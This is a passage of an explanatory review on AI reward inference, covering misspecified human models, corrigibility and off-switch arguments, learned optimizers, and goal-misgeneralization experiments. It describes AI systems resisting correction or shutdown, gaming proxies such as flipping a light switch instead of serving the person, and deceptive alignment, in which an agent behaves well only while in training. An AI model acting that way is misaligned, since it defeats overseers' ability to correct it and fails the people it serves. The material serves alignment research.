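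More evidence eventually corrects this error, because people still choose their preferred drink more often than not. But when choices are systematically biased, more evidence can strengthen the wrong conclusion. If someone prefers tea but takes coffee 60% of the time because it is closer, then after 50 choices coffee will lead by ten on average. With that lead, the network assigns a probability of over 99.999% to the person preferring coffee.

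*Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct model of a person's irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. In random decision problems and a simulated driving task, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes even made inference easier. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to the only reward within four steps. Under the Boltzmann model, this is evidence that the more distant reward cannot be much better, although the person never considered that reward.

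How much damage a small error in the human model does depends on the kind of error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, it is possible to construct, for any set of demonstrations, a person whose behaviour is almost identical to the human model's but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction changes the person's probabilities in narrow spikes at exactly the actions in the data, which hardly alters the overall distribution but can completely change which reward fits best.

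Real people are unlikely to have biases that line up so neatly with the data. Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues prove that the error in the reward is limited by the error in the human model:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred reward, π* is the person's real behaviour, and π̃ is the human model. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the limit on the reward error. Roughly, the condition is that once a rising reward has made an action less likely, a further rise can't make it more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes them switch to vanilla.

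Some simple navigation problems violate this condition. But in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward, even with a bias derived from real players. The theorem concerns the single best-fitting reward and assumes that the data could identify the true one. It does not bound how badly an assistant might perform in a new environment, where a small error in the reward could have large consequences.

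Other researchers have studied particular departures from the standard models. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine how far behaviour can depart from the optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models before the inferred reward is wrong. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who are still learning how to get what they want, and prove guarantees for some inference methods while showing that guarantees are impossible in other cases. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a person's mistakes as the result of imperfect memory and infers their hidden traits, but it assumes that the person knows how the environment works and that the same knowledge is built into the inference method.

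### What language models assume about people

A language model learns its model of human behavior from its training data, without anyone specifying it. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested what several language models had learned by asking them to predict people's choices between gambles. One choice might be between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. The researchers had records of people's real choices for 9,831 such problems.

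When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected winnings. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with those choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were noisier, correlating at about 0.48 with people's real choices and 0.28 with the choices that maximise expected winnings. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to the human data.

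Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem by showing models pairs of decisions about sweets and asking which was stronger evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 decisions correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. But people also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so this agreement does not mean that either ranking reflects what the person really wanted. A user might find an assistant's guesses about other people sensible even when they are wrong.

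Researchers at HSE University and the University of Lausanne later found a similar bias in AI models playing a guessing game. Players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Perfect reasoners would all pick zero, but people usually pick higher numbers. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost because they overestimated how logically their opponents would play. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models tested.

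Most work on newer models studies their own choices, which are only indirect evidence of what they expect from people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains by default. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choices between standard and premium products. Describing a purchase as a treat made every model more likely to choose the premium product, as it does with people. But theories of human choice predict that price will matter less and quality will matter more, and this happened in only 26% of the combinations of model and description across the ten models where they could measure it. A language model that assumes people choose as it does could therefore misread them in ways other than overestimating their rationality.

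### When the prior leaves out the true reward

A reward with a prior probability of zero has a posterior probability of zero, whatever the person does. As evidence accumulates, the posterior concentrates on whichever of the remaining rewards best predicts the behaviour, even if none of them is right.

Suppose the training prior contains only people who like the taste of coffee and people who like the taste of tea, but a real person just wants caffeine. They choose coffee over herbal tea ten times, and the assistant becomes 99.9998% sure that they like the taste of coffee. One day only decaffeinated coffee and strong black tea are left. The assistant fetches the decaf, and the person swaps it for the tea. A coffee lover would do this 20% of the time, so the assistant treats the swap as a slip and fetches decaf again. The person has to swap the drinks nine times before the assistant considers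 it worth asking what they want.

Now suppose 1% of the simulated people had wanted caffeine, with 29% preferring the taste of coffee and 70% the taste of tea. After the same ten choices, the assistant would start asking after only two swaps. A small prior probability on the true reward is enough if later evidence can distinguish that reward from the others.

This example bears on a well-known argument that uncertainty makes an assistant accept correction, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out in 2017 using a robot with an off switch. Suppose the robot gives its planned action a 60% chance of being worth +1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting is worth 0.2 on average. If the robot lets a person who knows the true value veto the action, the average rises to 0.6, because the bad outcome is replaced by zero. But the benefit the robot expects depends on its own uncertainty, so if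 it is already almost certain that the action is good, it expects almost no benefit from allowing a veto.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when that certainty is mistaken. A human advises a system that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of games, a programming error reverses the sign, so the system values the risky option at 2 + 52θ. This is always more than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky option whatever the human advises. In 5% of all games, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so it loses 50. The best possible result in any game is 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

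A shutdown button does not help if the faulty system can decide whether to obey it, because the system expects a higher reward from carrying on. Hard-coding obedience lets the human achieve an average of 0.9, but the problem returns if the system can take a route that avoids the button. The off-switch theorems do not apply because they require a correct posterior, and the system cannot learn that its sign is wrong.

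One reply is to make the system uncertain about more things. If the faulty system in Carey's game had assigned a 1% chance to a sign error, and the human gave the wrong advice 0.5% of the time, a single recommendation to take the safe option would have raised that chance to about 50%. The risky option would then have had an expected value of about −11, so the system would have followed the advice. Carey accepts that the theorems hold if the prior covers everything that could matter, but doubts that designers can achieve this, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. The system would remain incorrigible with respect to any error its prior left out.

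Another proposal is to test the system's model of the human before relying on it. The system follows instructions for a while, checks whether it could have predicted them, and defers permanently if it could not. Carey points out that this check also depends on how the system describes the world. If its inputs label both regular and decaffeinated coffee as "coffee", the system could predict every instruction correctly and still keep fetching the wrong kind.

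Carey therefore favours a small, verified shutdown module that still works when the rest of the system is badly wrong. He thinks such a system could probably still be described as an assistance game. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, accepts the basic point that a system may resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is badly specified. Uncertainty still gives the system a reason to accept correction, but only for mistakes it considers possible.

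### Training agents to notice unfamiliar situations

A Bayes-optimal agent treats its prior as correct even in situations unlike any in training. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, call such an agent ambiguity-neutral, and changed meta-training to produce agents that respond to unfamiliar situations differently. In their main experiments, the agent chooses one of two urns and receives points that depend on the colour of a marble drawn from it. Training has two stages:

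1. Train 20 networks separately on urns with red, green and white marbles. They reach similar estimates for these urns, but they disagree about urns with new colours because they started from different random weights.
2. Fix those networks and train another network to choose an urn. It receives the average and spread of their estimates, without seeing the marbles. Some of its training urns also contain blue marbles, which the 20 networks have never seen.

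When blue marbles lost points, the final network learned to avoid urns that the 20 networks disagreed about. It also avoided urns with yellow marbles, which none of the networks had seen. When blue marbles earned points, it sought out urns with yellow marbles. The designers can therefore choose how the agent responds to unfamiliar situations. For example, they could reward an assistant for asking a question whenever the networks disagree.

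This method detects unfamiliar inputs, so it would not catch every error described above. Two coffee choices in a row are common in training, so 20 well-trained networks would all output 0.873, even if real people were only 60% reliable. They could also all infer that a caffeine lover likes the taste of coffee, because none was trained on caffeine lovers. The method would help most when the kitchen contained a drink the networks had never seen.

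### Telling a specification fault from a network fault

When a network infers the wrong reward, the designers need to know whether to change the training setup or train the network better. If they can compute the exact Bayesian answer under the training prior and human model, they can split the error in two:

network − truth = (network − exact) + (exact − truth)

Here "truth" means the probability that a correct prior and human model would give. The first part of the error comes from the network and the second from the specification. If people are 60% reliable but the designers assumed 80%, three networks might report the following probabilities after two coffee choices:

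| Network's answer | Exact answer | Correct answer | Network error | Specification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.491 | 0 | 0.382 |
| 0.950 | 0.873 | 0.491 | 0.077 | 0.382 |
| 0.491 | 0.873 | 0.491 | −0.382 | 0.382 |

The first network has already learned exactly what it was trained to learn, so better training cannot help it. The second has both faults. The third gives the correct answer only because its two errors cancel, so further training could make its answer worse. Something similar may explain why the Bayes-tuned Gemma model recommended flights better than its Bayesian teacher when users made mistakes.

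Rabinowitz and colleagues ran a test of this kind with randomly moving agents and traced the network's errors on new populations to the training prior. A fault in the network itself is harder to trace, because it could come from too little training, a poor architecture or a proxy objective.

The exact posterior is often unavailable. In the Minecraft game, there are about 10^400 possible houses, and some of the simulated builders choose their actions by tree search, so comparing all the houses is infeasible. For an ordinary language model, nobody knows the prior or the human model implicit in its training text. The posterior is also undefined for behaviour that has zero probability under every reward in the prior.

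Designers can still run a weaker test whenever they have a simulator, because they know each simulated person's reward. Among the cases where the network reports an 80% probability for some preference, about 80% of the simulated people should have that preference. If the network fails this test, the error is in its inference. A network that ignored the evidence and always reported the prior would pass, so passing does not prove that the inference is exact. If a network passes with simulated people but fails with real ones, the most likely cause is an error in the specification, although the network may also be handling unfamiliar behaviour badly.

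With real people, the designers also need an independent way to find out what each person wants. They can ask, but people's answers often don't match their choices, as in Qiu and colleagues' flight task. The designers then have to decide, without help from the diagnostic, whether to trust the answers or the choices.

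## Whether a trained inferrer can have an objective of its own

A test of a network's inferences can miss a proxy objective. Suppose that in every simulated kitchen, a green light came on when the assistant delivered the drink the person preferred. A network whose objective is to turn on the light would still have to infer which drink that was, so its posterior could match the exact posterior at every step.

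### What counts as a learned optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A learned optimizer is a trained network that fits this description. Because the definition depends on how a system works rather than what it achieves, a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching for a shape that would. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define", and other researchers use broader definitions.

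Hubinger and colleagues expect learned optimizers mainly where tasks vary a lot. Tic-tac-toe doesn't need one, because a few fixed rules are enough for perfect play, but chess has too many positions for that. A toy model in the paper gives the total search effort that goes into each situation as

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total effort available to training, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. N is the number of situations, each of which needs its own policy. x is the effort the network puts into searching in each situation, and f(x) is the effort training needs to produce a network that can search that well. Training has to divide its remaining effort, P − f(x), among all N situations, while the network can use all of x on the current one. If f(x) were x², for example, the best x would be N/2, as long as P were large enough. With ten times as many situations,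 the best x would then be ten times as large.

Training that favours simple networks may also favour search, since a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than a list of every turn in one long maze. Memory also helps, because a network can use it to store intermediate results during a search. Penalising computation time should discourage search, because ready-made rules run faster. Gradual training may also fail to find a search procedure that improves the score only once most of its parts are in place.

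People often plan, so a network trained to infer their rewards by predicting their behavior may learn a planning ability that it can reuse for its own choices. Where exact inference requires a plan for every candidate reward, this ability could be useful to the network before it takes any action.

Designers can also build the search in, as they did in AssistanceZero, the house-building assistant. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to reduce the benefit of learning a second search procedure. Building the search in also lets designers train the objective directly, although a learned prediction of the objective can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

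Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote both this paper and the first experimental test of whether meta-trained networks are Bayes-optimal. *Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019), an essay published between the two, distinguishes being optimised for an objective from optimising for it. Evolution selected humans for replication, but if people cared about replication itself, many more of them would donate sperm or eggs. Similarly, showing that training has optimised a network for reward does not show that the network pursues reward, or anything at all.

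### Four explanations for the same score

At least four kinds of network could score near the Bayesian optimum:

- **Learned rules.** The network goes from the history to an action without searching over plans.
- **Planning for the person.** The network infers what the person wants and searches for actions that achieve it.
- **Planning for a fixed proxy.** The network searches for actions that achieve something else, such as turning on the light, which went along with reward in training.
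- **Planning for the score.** The network infers what the training signal rewards, which need not be what the person wants, and searches for actions that earn it.

In the kitchen, all four can behave identically. With a reward of 1 for the right drink, a penalty of 0.2 for asking and a prior of 0.3 for coffee, as before, the best policy depends only on how often the person has chosen each drink. The policy is to fetch tea if tea is ahead, fetch coffee if coffee is ahead by two or more, and ask otherwise. A network could store these three rules and get the highest possible score without representing a probability or comparing plans.

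A network that plans for the person would reach the same decisions by comparing the expected reward of each action. A network that plans for the light would also reach them, provided its objective includes the penalty for asking. Without that penalty, it would ask even after ten coffee choices, which would lower its training score. A network that plans for the score would reach the same decisions too, because the simulator awards points for exactly what the simulated person wants.

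Meta-training eliminates many proxies. The preferred drink changes between episodes, so a network that always aimed for coffee would score badly. Unless something in the kitchen reveals the preferred drink, a proxy that survives training has to make the network use the same evidence about the person as the true reward does, and the light meets this requirement.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can acquire information about its training objective. Training can build the information into the network's own objective, or the network can get it from its inputs and use it as a fact about the world. A reward inferrer has to get θ from its inputs, because θ is new in every episode. In the intended case, the network's objective points to its estimate of θ, so it pursues whatever this person turns out to want. If its objective is instead to turn on the light, it uses the same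 estimate only to predict which drink will do that.

### Cases that separate them

Suppose tea sells out on Monday and Tuesday, and the person takes coffee both days because it is the only drink left. Both types of person would do this, so the choices are no evidence of a preference, and the probability that the person prefers coffee stays at 0.3. When tea is back on Wednesday, the best action is to ask, which is worth 0.8. A network that only counts choices would have coffee ahead by two and fetch it, which is worth 0.3.

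This case distinguishes inference from copying, but all three kinds of planner would pass it. A more elaborate rule, such as counting a choice only when both drinks were available, would also pass. If sold-out days were common in training, the best-scoring rule-based network would have to contain a rule like this.

Adding a switch under the light would distinguish a network that plans for the light from one that plans for the person. The first network can use the switch to turn on the light without penalty, which is worth 1 under its objective, while asking and then delivering the right drink is worth only 0.8. It therefore flips the switch and leaves the person without a drink. The second network ignores the switch, because turning on the light does nothing for someone who wants tea. Cutting the power to the light also distinguishes the two, because the first network then has no reason to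 fetch anything.

The planner that pursues the score is harder to predict. If the simulator calculated the score from θ, flipping the switch would earn nothing, but if the training equipment awarded a point whenever a sensor detected the light, flipping the switch would earn the maximum score. In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik argues that a policy cannot pursue the reward signal itself, because ordinary training uses the signal only to adjust the policy between actions. But many meta-trained networks receive the signal as an input. The bandit players needed to see each payout to adapt, so training could have given them an objective that concerns the payout reading.

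A score can also differ from what the person wants even when the equipment works. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with the means of reaching them. Suppose someone drinks coffee to stay awake at work, and the designers award a point for every coffee delivered. A planner that maximizes the score still brings coffee on the person's day off, when one that served the person's goals would let them sleep. This is a failure of outer alignment, so making the network follow its training signal more faithfully would not help.

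| How the network chooses | Two ordinary coffee choices | Two coffee choices with tea sold out | Light has a switch | Coffee drinker's day off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that counts choices | Fetches coffee | Fetches coffee | Depends on how the rule generalises | Fetches coffee |
| Plans for the person | Fetches coffee | Asks | Ignores the switch | Lets them sleep |
| Plans for the light | Fetches coffee | Asks | Flips the switch | Does whatever turns on the light |
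| Plans for the score | Fetches coffee | Asks | Flips the switch only if that earns points | Fetches coffee |

Looking inside the network helps only if researchers examine the right part. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced a flight-recommendation model's belief about the user, its recommendations changed to match. A drinks assistant that planned for the light would pass the same test. If researchers made it represent the person as a tea lover, it would fetch tea, because it would then expect tea to turn on the light. To tell the two objectives apart, researchers would have to change the network's expectation about the light without changing its belief about the person.

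Watching the assistant has a similar limitation. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. In the training kitchens, delivering the right drink and turning on the light always go together, so no number of those episodes could separate the two objectives, though one episode with a switch could.

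### Whether Bayes-optimality rules out a separate objective

Ortega and colleagues showed that a fully optimised meta-learner is Bayes-optimal, and Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks converge on the Bayesian solution and keep track of the same information. A Bayes-optimal assistant takes the actions with the highest expected reward for the person, which seems to leave no room for another objective. The argument that a trained inferrer has no objective of its own therefore assumes that training reaches the optimum, that matching behaviour implies matching computation, and that the match holds beyond the training tasks.

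There is strong evidence that training reaches the optimum for coins and two-armed bandits. But Mikulik and colleagues warn that networks may fall short of it on more complex problems, and they call for further study of the solutions that would result. The house-building game supports their warning, because one standard training method produced an assistant that built nothing.

Near-optimal performance does not rule out a proxy either. Suppose one training kitchen in 10,000 has a switch under the light. A network that planned for the light would lose less than 0.0001 points per episode on average. A comparison over 500 episodes, the number Mikulik and colleagues used, would include such a kitchen only about 5% of the time.

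Matching behaviour does not imply matching computation. The three stored rules for the kitchen are a counterexample. Mikulik and colleagues did find some evidence of matching computation, because their networks' memories contained the relevant counts. But a network that plans for the light and one that plans for the person could have the same memory states and outputs throughout training, so both would pass that comparison.

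A policy is Bayes-optimal only relative to an objective, so even if the network's computation perfectly matched that of a Bayes-optimal policy, the match would not show which objective the network has. In the training kitchens, the same policy is Bayes-optimal for turning on the light and for delivering the right drink.

The optimality theorem does not cover histories that never occur in training. Mikulik's essay gives the example of an agent trained in mazes where the exit door is always red. In test mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent might still head for the door, blunder into walls, or competently find the red objects every time. All three are compatible with perfect performance in training.

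Training can fail to separate two objectives even when the training data show which one is rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward when a lamp lights up, which happens ten seconds after the agent presses a button. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises lamplight, so a training process that scores only behaviour gives both the same score.

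The best defence of this premise is to broaden the training tasks. A designer with a simulator can add switches, dead bulbs and sold-out drinks, and each addition makes some proxies score worse. If training covered every situation the assistant would face, and its behaviour were optimal in all of them, its internal objective would make no practical difference. Mikulik accepts this in the essay but points out that designers can't train on everything.

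Hubinger and colleagues estimate how demanding such coverage could be. If training finds shorter objectives more easily, then for each objective shorter than the intended one, designers need a situation that distinguishes the two. An objective that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million shorter competitors, and every extra bit doubles the number. One situation can eliminate many competitors at once, so designers might not need a million situations, but they would still need to think of the right ones.

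Bayes-optimality is therefore good evidence about what a network does on tasks like those in training, but only weak evidence about why it behaves that way. The near-exact matches to Bayes-optimal behavior on bandit tasks don't rule out a separate objective, because the only way to raise the payout reading in those experiments was to pull a lever that paid out.

### Whether adapting in context makes a network an optimizer

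Others have concluded the opposite, that a network that learns with its weights fixed is already a learned optimizer and therefore dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues gave this view some support in 2019 when they described work such as Wang and colleagues' bandit-playing networks as the machine learning research closest to producing learned optimizers. In later online debates, some alignment researchers took the bandit result as evidence that learned optimizers would be common and hard to avoid.

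Critics answered that anyone who knew the theory should have expected the result. The payout rates are hidden, so any good policy has to depend on past payouts, just as a good Pong player has to respond to where the ball is. A network that scores well on bandits must therefore adapt, whatever happens inside it. The bandit result shows that training can find an adaptive policy, but it doesn't show that the policy performs any search.

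Defenders replied that adaptation ranges from simple responses to general-purpose learning, and that training on harder tasks should push networks towards the latter. They also argued that meta-trained networks can find exits in unfamiliar mazes, which seems to require something like search. The maze results are the better evidence because the agent has to choose a whole route, but an agent can find an exit without comparing routes before it moves. *From Memories to Maps* is one attempt to settle such questions by studying the mechanisms inside transformers trained on grids and branching mazes.

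Part of the dispute is about what "learned optimizer" means. If it means anything that adapts quickly, then every generally capable system is one, and calling a bandit player one adds no information about its objective. The label is informative under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, but researchers have to look inside the network to know whether it applies.

### The algorithm distillation dispute

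The same argument arose over a more ambitious experiment. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded reinforcement learning agents as they improved over many episodes and trained a transformer to predict the agents' next actions. With its weights fixed, the transformer then improved at new tasks by trial and error, and it learned from fewer attempts than the algorithm that had produced its training data. Some readers saw this as strong evidence of a learned optimizer.

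Marks (2022), in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, offered a more mundane explanation. In one of the paper's settings, Dark Room, the agent has to find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid. The 81 possible tasks differ only in the goal's location, which stays the same across episodes. A short rule is enough for these tasks: if an earlier episode ended in reward, go back to where it ended, and otherwise wander around. This would also explain the faster learning, since a single success reveals where the goal is.

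Laskin and colleagues also found that a transformer trained only on expert demonstrations could not adapt. Marks points out that the expert always succeeded, so the demonstrations contained no examples of how to respond to failure. The result therefore may not show that the transformer trained on records of learning had learned something deeper. The training data for the oracle-tuned flight models had a similar gap, since it contained no examples of a user correcting a recommendation.

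The strongest reply to Marks is that the experiments also included tasks with a combinatorial structure and tasks where the agent saw only images, which make a single short rule less plausible. Marks thinks the objection applies equally to the other experiments, but discusses only Dark Room in detail and did not test whether the trained transformer follows the proposed rule. Marks would accept success on a substantially different task as strong evidence, such as a transformer trained only on Dark Room learning in context to collect keys and unlock boxes. Without a test like that, the results show that a transformer can acquire a useful way of adapting, but not how general it is.

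### Danger without search, and search without danger

A network doesn't need to search to pursue an outcome reliably. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes processes that try many options and keep the best from those that steer a single course using feedback. Thermostats and heat-seeking missiles are of the second kind, and so is a bandit player, because every pull counts and can't be undone. Demski objects that the definition of an optimizer used by Hubinger and colleagues excludes such controllers, which might also cause severe harm if they steer towards the wrong thing.

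In the kitchen light example, a controller and a network that searches over plans could behave differently. A controller might follow the rule "when the light is off, repeat whatever last turned it on". It would fetch drinks until it bumped the switch by accident, then use the switch from then on. A network that searched over plans could flip the switch the first time it saw one. Both would fail the person, but designers could catch the controller's failure earlier by watching it repeat the accident. Mikulik's essay also allows for this possibility, since it treats "optimiser" mainly as a way of talking about goal-directed behaviour.

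A network that searches is harmless in this respect if it searches for what the person wants. AssistanceZero used tree search throughout its training, and people who built houses with it needed fewer actions. A learned optimizer is dangerous when its objective conflicts with what people want and it has enough ability and opportunity to act on that objective.

Hubinger and colleagues consider deceptive alignment especially dangerous. In this scenario, a network pursues its training objective only to stop training from changing the objective it already has. Their example is an agent that is trained to reach corner A of a grid but whose own objective is to reach corner B. Training covers the first two of five episodes. If the agent goes to B straight away, training corrects it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and then switches to B, it reaches B three times.

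This strategy requires an objective that extends beyond the current episode, some knowledge of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of correction will end. Adapting within an episode does not by itself produce any of these. The kitchen network's inputs contain only drinks and choices, so it has little chance of learning that it is in training. More general systems could learn this. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts technology stocks and receives data about current AI as part of its job. It might work out from that data how its developers trained it.

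## Experiments on learned objectives and internal planning

A switch under the kitchen light would distinguish an assistant that plans for the light from one that plans for the person. Since 2021, researchers have run similar tests in video games, training an agent in levels where two goals coincide and then testing it in levels where the goals require different actions. The agent's behaviour in the new levels can rule out some of the four explanations for a near-optimal score, but it can't show whether a network searches over plans. Other researchers have therefore looked for search inside the networks. Most of these networks had a fixed goal and no person to learn about, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward inferrers.

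### Moving the reward away from its proxy

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but uses its skills for something other than the training reward.

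Experiments in mazes gave similar results. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to open chests for reward in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

Both "run right" and "reach the end wall" are proxies that fit the CoinRun result. To distinguish them, the team made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. Inferring the agent's objective from those estimates would have led to the wrong prediction that it would stop there. AssistanceZero could have a similar mismatch between its goal head and its action head when its search is off.

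Langosco and colleagues also asked whether such behaviour counts as pursuing a goal, and used Bayesian reward inference to test this. In a small grid world, they compared how likely an agent was to take a given path if it was heading for some square and if it was following an unoptimised rule. A path to the goal's old location had a probability of over 99.9% of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 6.7% for a path that got stuck. But a short rule such as "keep moving right" can also produce goal-directed behaviour, and the researchers say that their work does not demonstrate learned optimizers.

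### How often training must separate the two

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but some other games need more. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that separated the proxy from the goal. Agents kept pursuing the proxy until that share reached about 10% in two of their three maze games, while 1% was enough in the third.

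Their theory generalises the earlier example in which only one training kitchen in 10,000 had a switch under the light. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. The agent can fail every separating level and still meet that standard if those levels make up at most ε of the total.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. An agent that pursues a proxy has high regret on the levels that expose it, so those levels come up more often. If training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent is within ε of optimal on any mix of the available levels. The strongest version, which used a program to calculate the best possible score for each level, avoided misgeneralization even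 when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. A version that estimated the best possible score from experience did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game.

The method also needs care when the reward is hidden. If 90% of people prefer tea, a Bayes-optimal assistant that hasn't seen any choices fetches tea, because that has an expected reward of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for asking. But fetching tea for a coffee drinker loses 1 point, while asking never loses more than 0.2, so an assistant trained to minimize its worst-case loss would ask everyone. Designers could avoid this by using regret to choose only the kitchens and still drawing people's preferences from the original prior.

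### Preferences left over from training

When a proxy and a goal coincide throughout training, small details can decide which one the agent learns. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version and traced the choice to the colour channel each agent used to detect its goal. An agent that relied on the green channel, for instance, would detect the yellow gem but not the red line. Which channel an agent used was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change its preference.

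Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested such forced choices systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and fitted a score for each object to the agent's choices, assuming that the agent chose Boltzmann-rationally. For 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fit, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not required this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between objects.

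Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the features of the current goal until their total reaches a fixed level. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and the level is 4:

| After training on | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
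|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The second stage stops once the red ring is worth 4, and it never lowers the value of the cross. In this simplified case, the trained agent prefers the object from its first stage to the one it trained on last. Designers who train an assistant in stages could face the same problem, because a proxy learned early can survive even if it is absent from the last stage. Brown and Young used one architecture and one random seed per agent, so the particular preferences may not carry over to other networks.

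*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. The goal the network learns then depends on factors such as its architecture, random seed and earlier training.

### An agent that followed a bad demonstrator

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest of these cases to a failed reward inferrer. An agent in a 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for each correct visit, loses reward for each wrong one, and receives its past rewards as an input. The order plays the role of θ. In training, the agent sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

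The team then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it, even though its inputs contained everything it needed to discover the mistake. It lost more and more reward and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. One natural description is that it had learned to follow its partner instead of working out the order.

A Bayesian description fits almost as well. Every training partner was an expert, so the training prior ruled out unreliable partners, and a penalty for copying the partner leaves the posterior undefined. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a proxy objective from a prior that excluded the truth. If even 5% of training partners had been anti-experts, a single penalty for copying one would have identified it, and continuing to follow it would clearly have been an error by the network. Shah and colleagues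 relay a suggestion to train with more varied partners, but they did not test it on this agent.

They also describe a language model that asked unnecessary questions. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the assistant asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. With one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right number of questions. With no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. An assistant that had learned to ask only when it was uncertain would have answered immediately. Every example dialogue included at least one question, so the examples were consistent with both asking only when uncertain and always asking at least once.

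Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not require a network to represent a goal internally, so these results do not show whether any of the networks plan.

### Plans inside game-playing networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in search. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the probes' predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. When the team made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded routes became more accurate.

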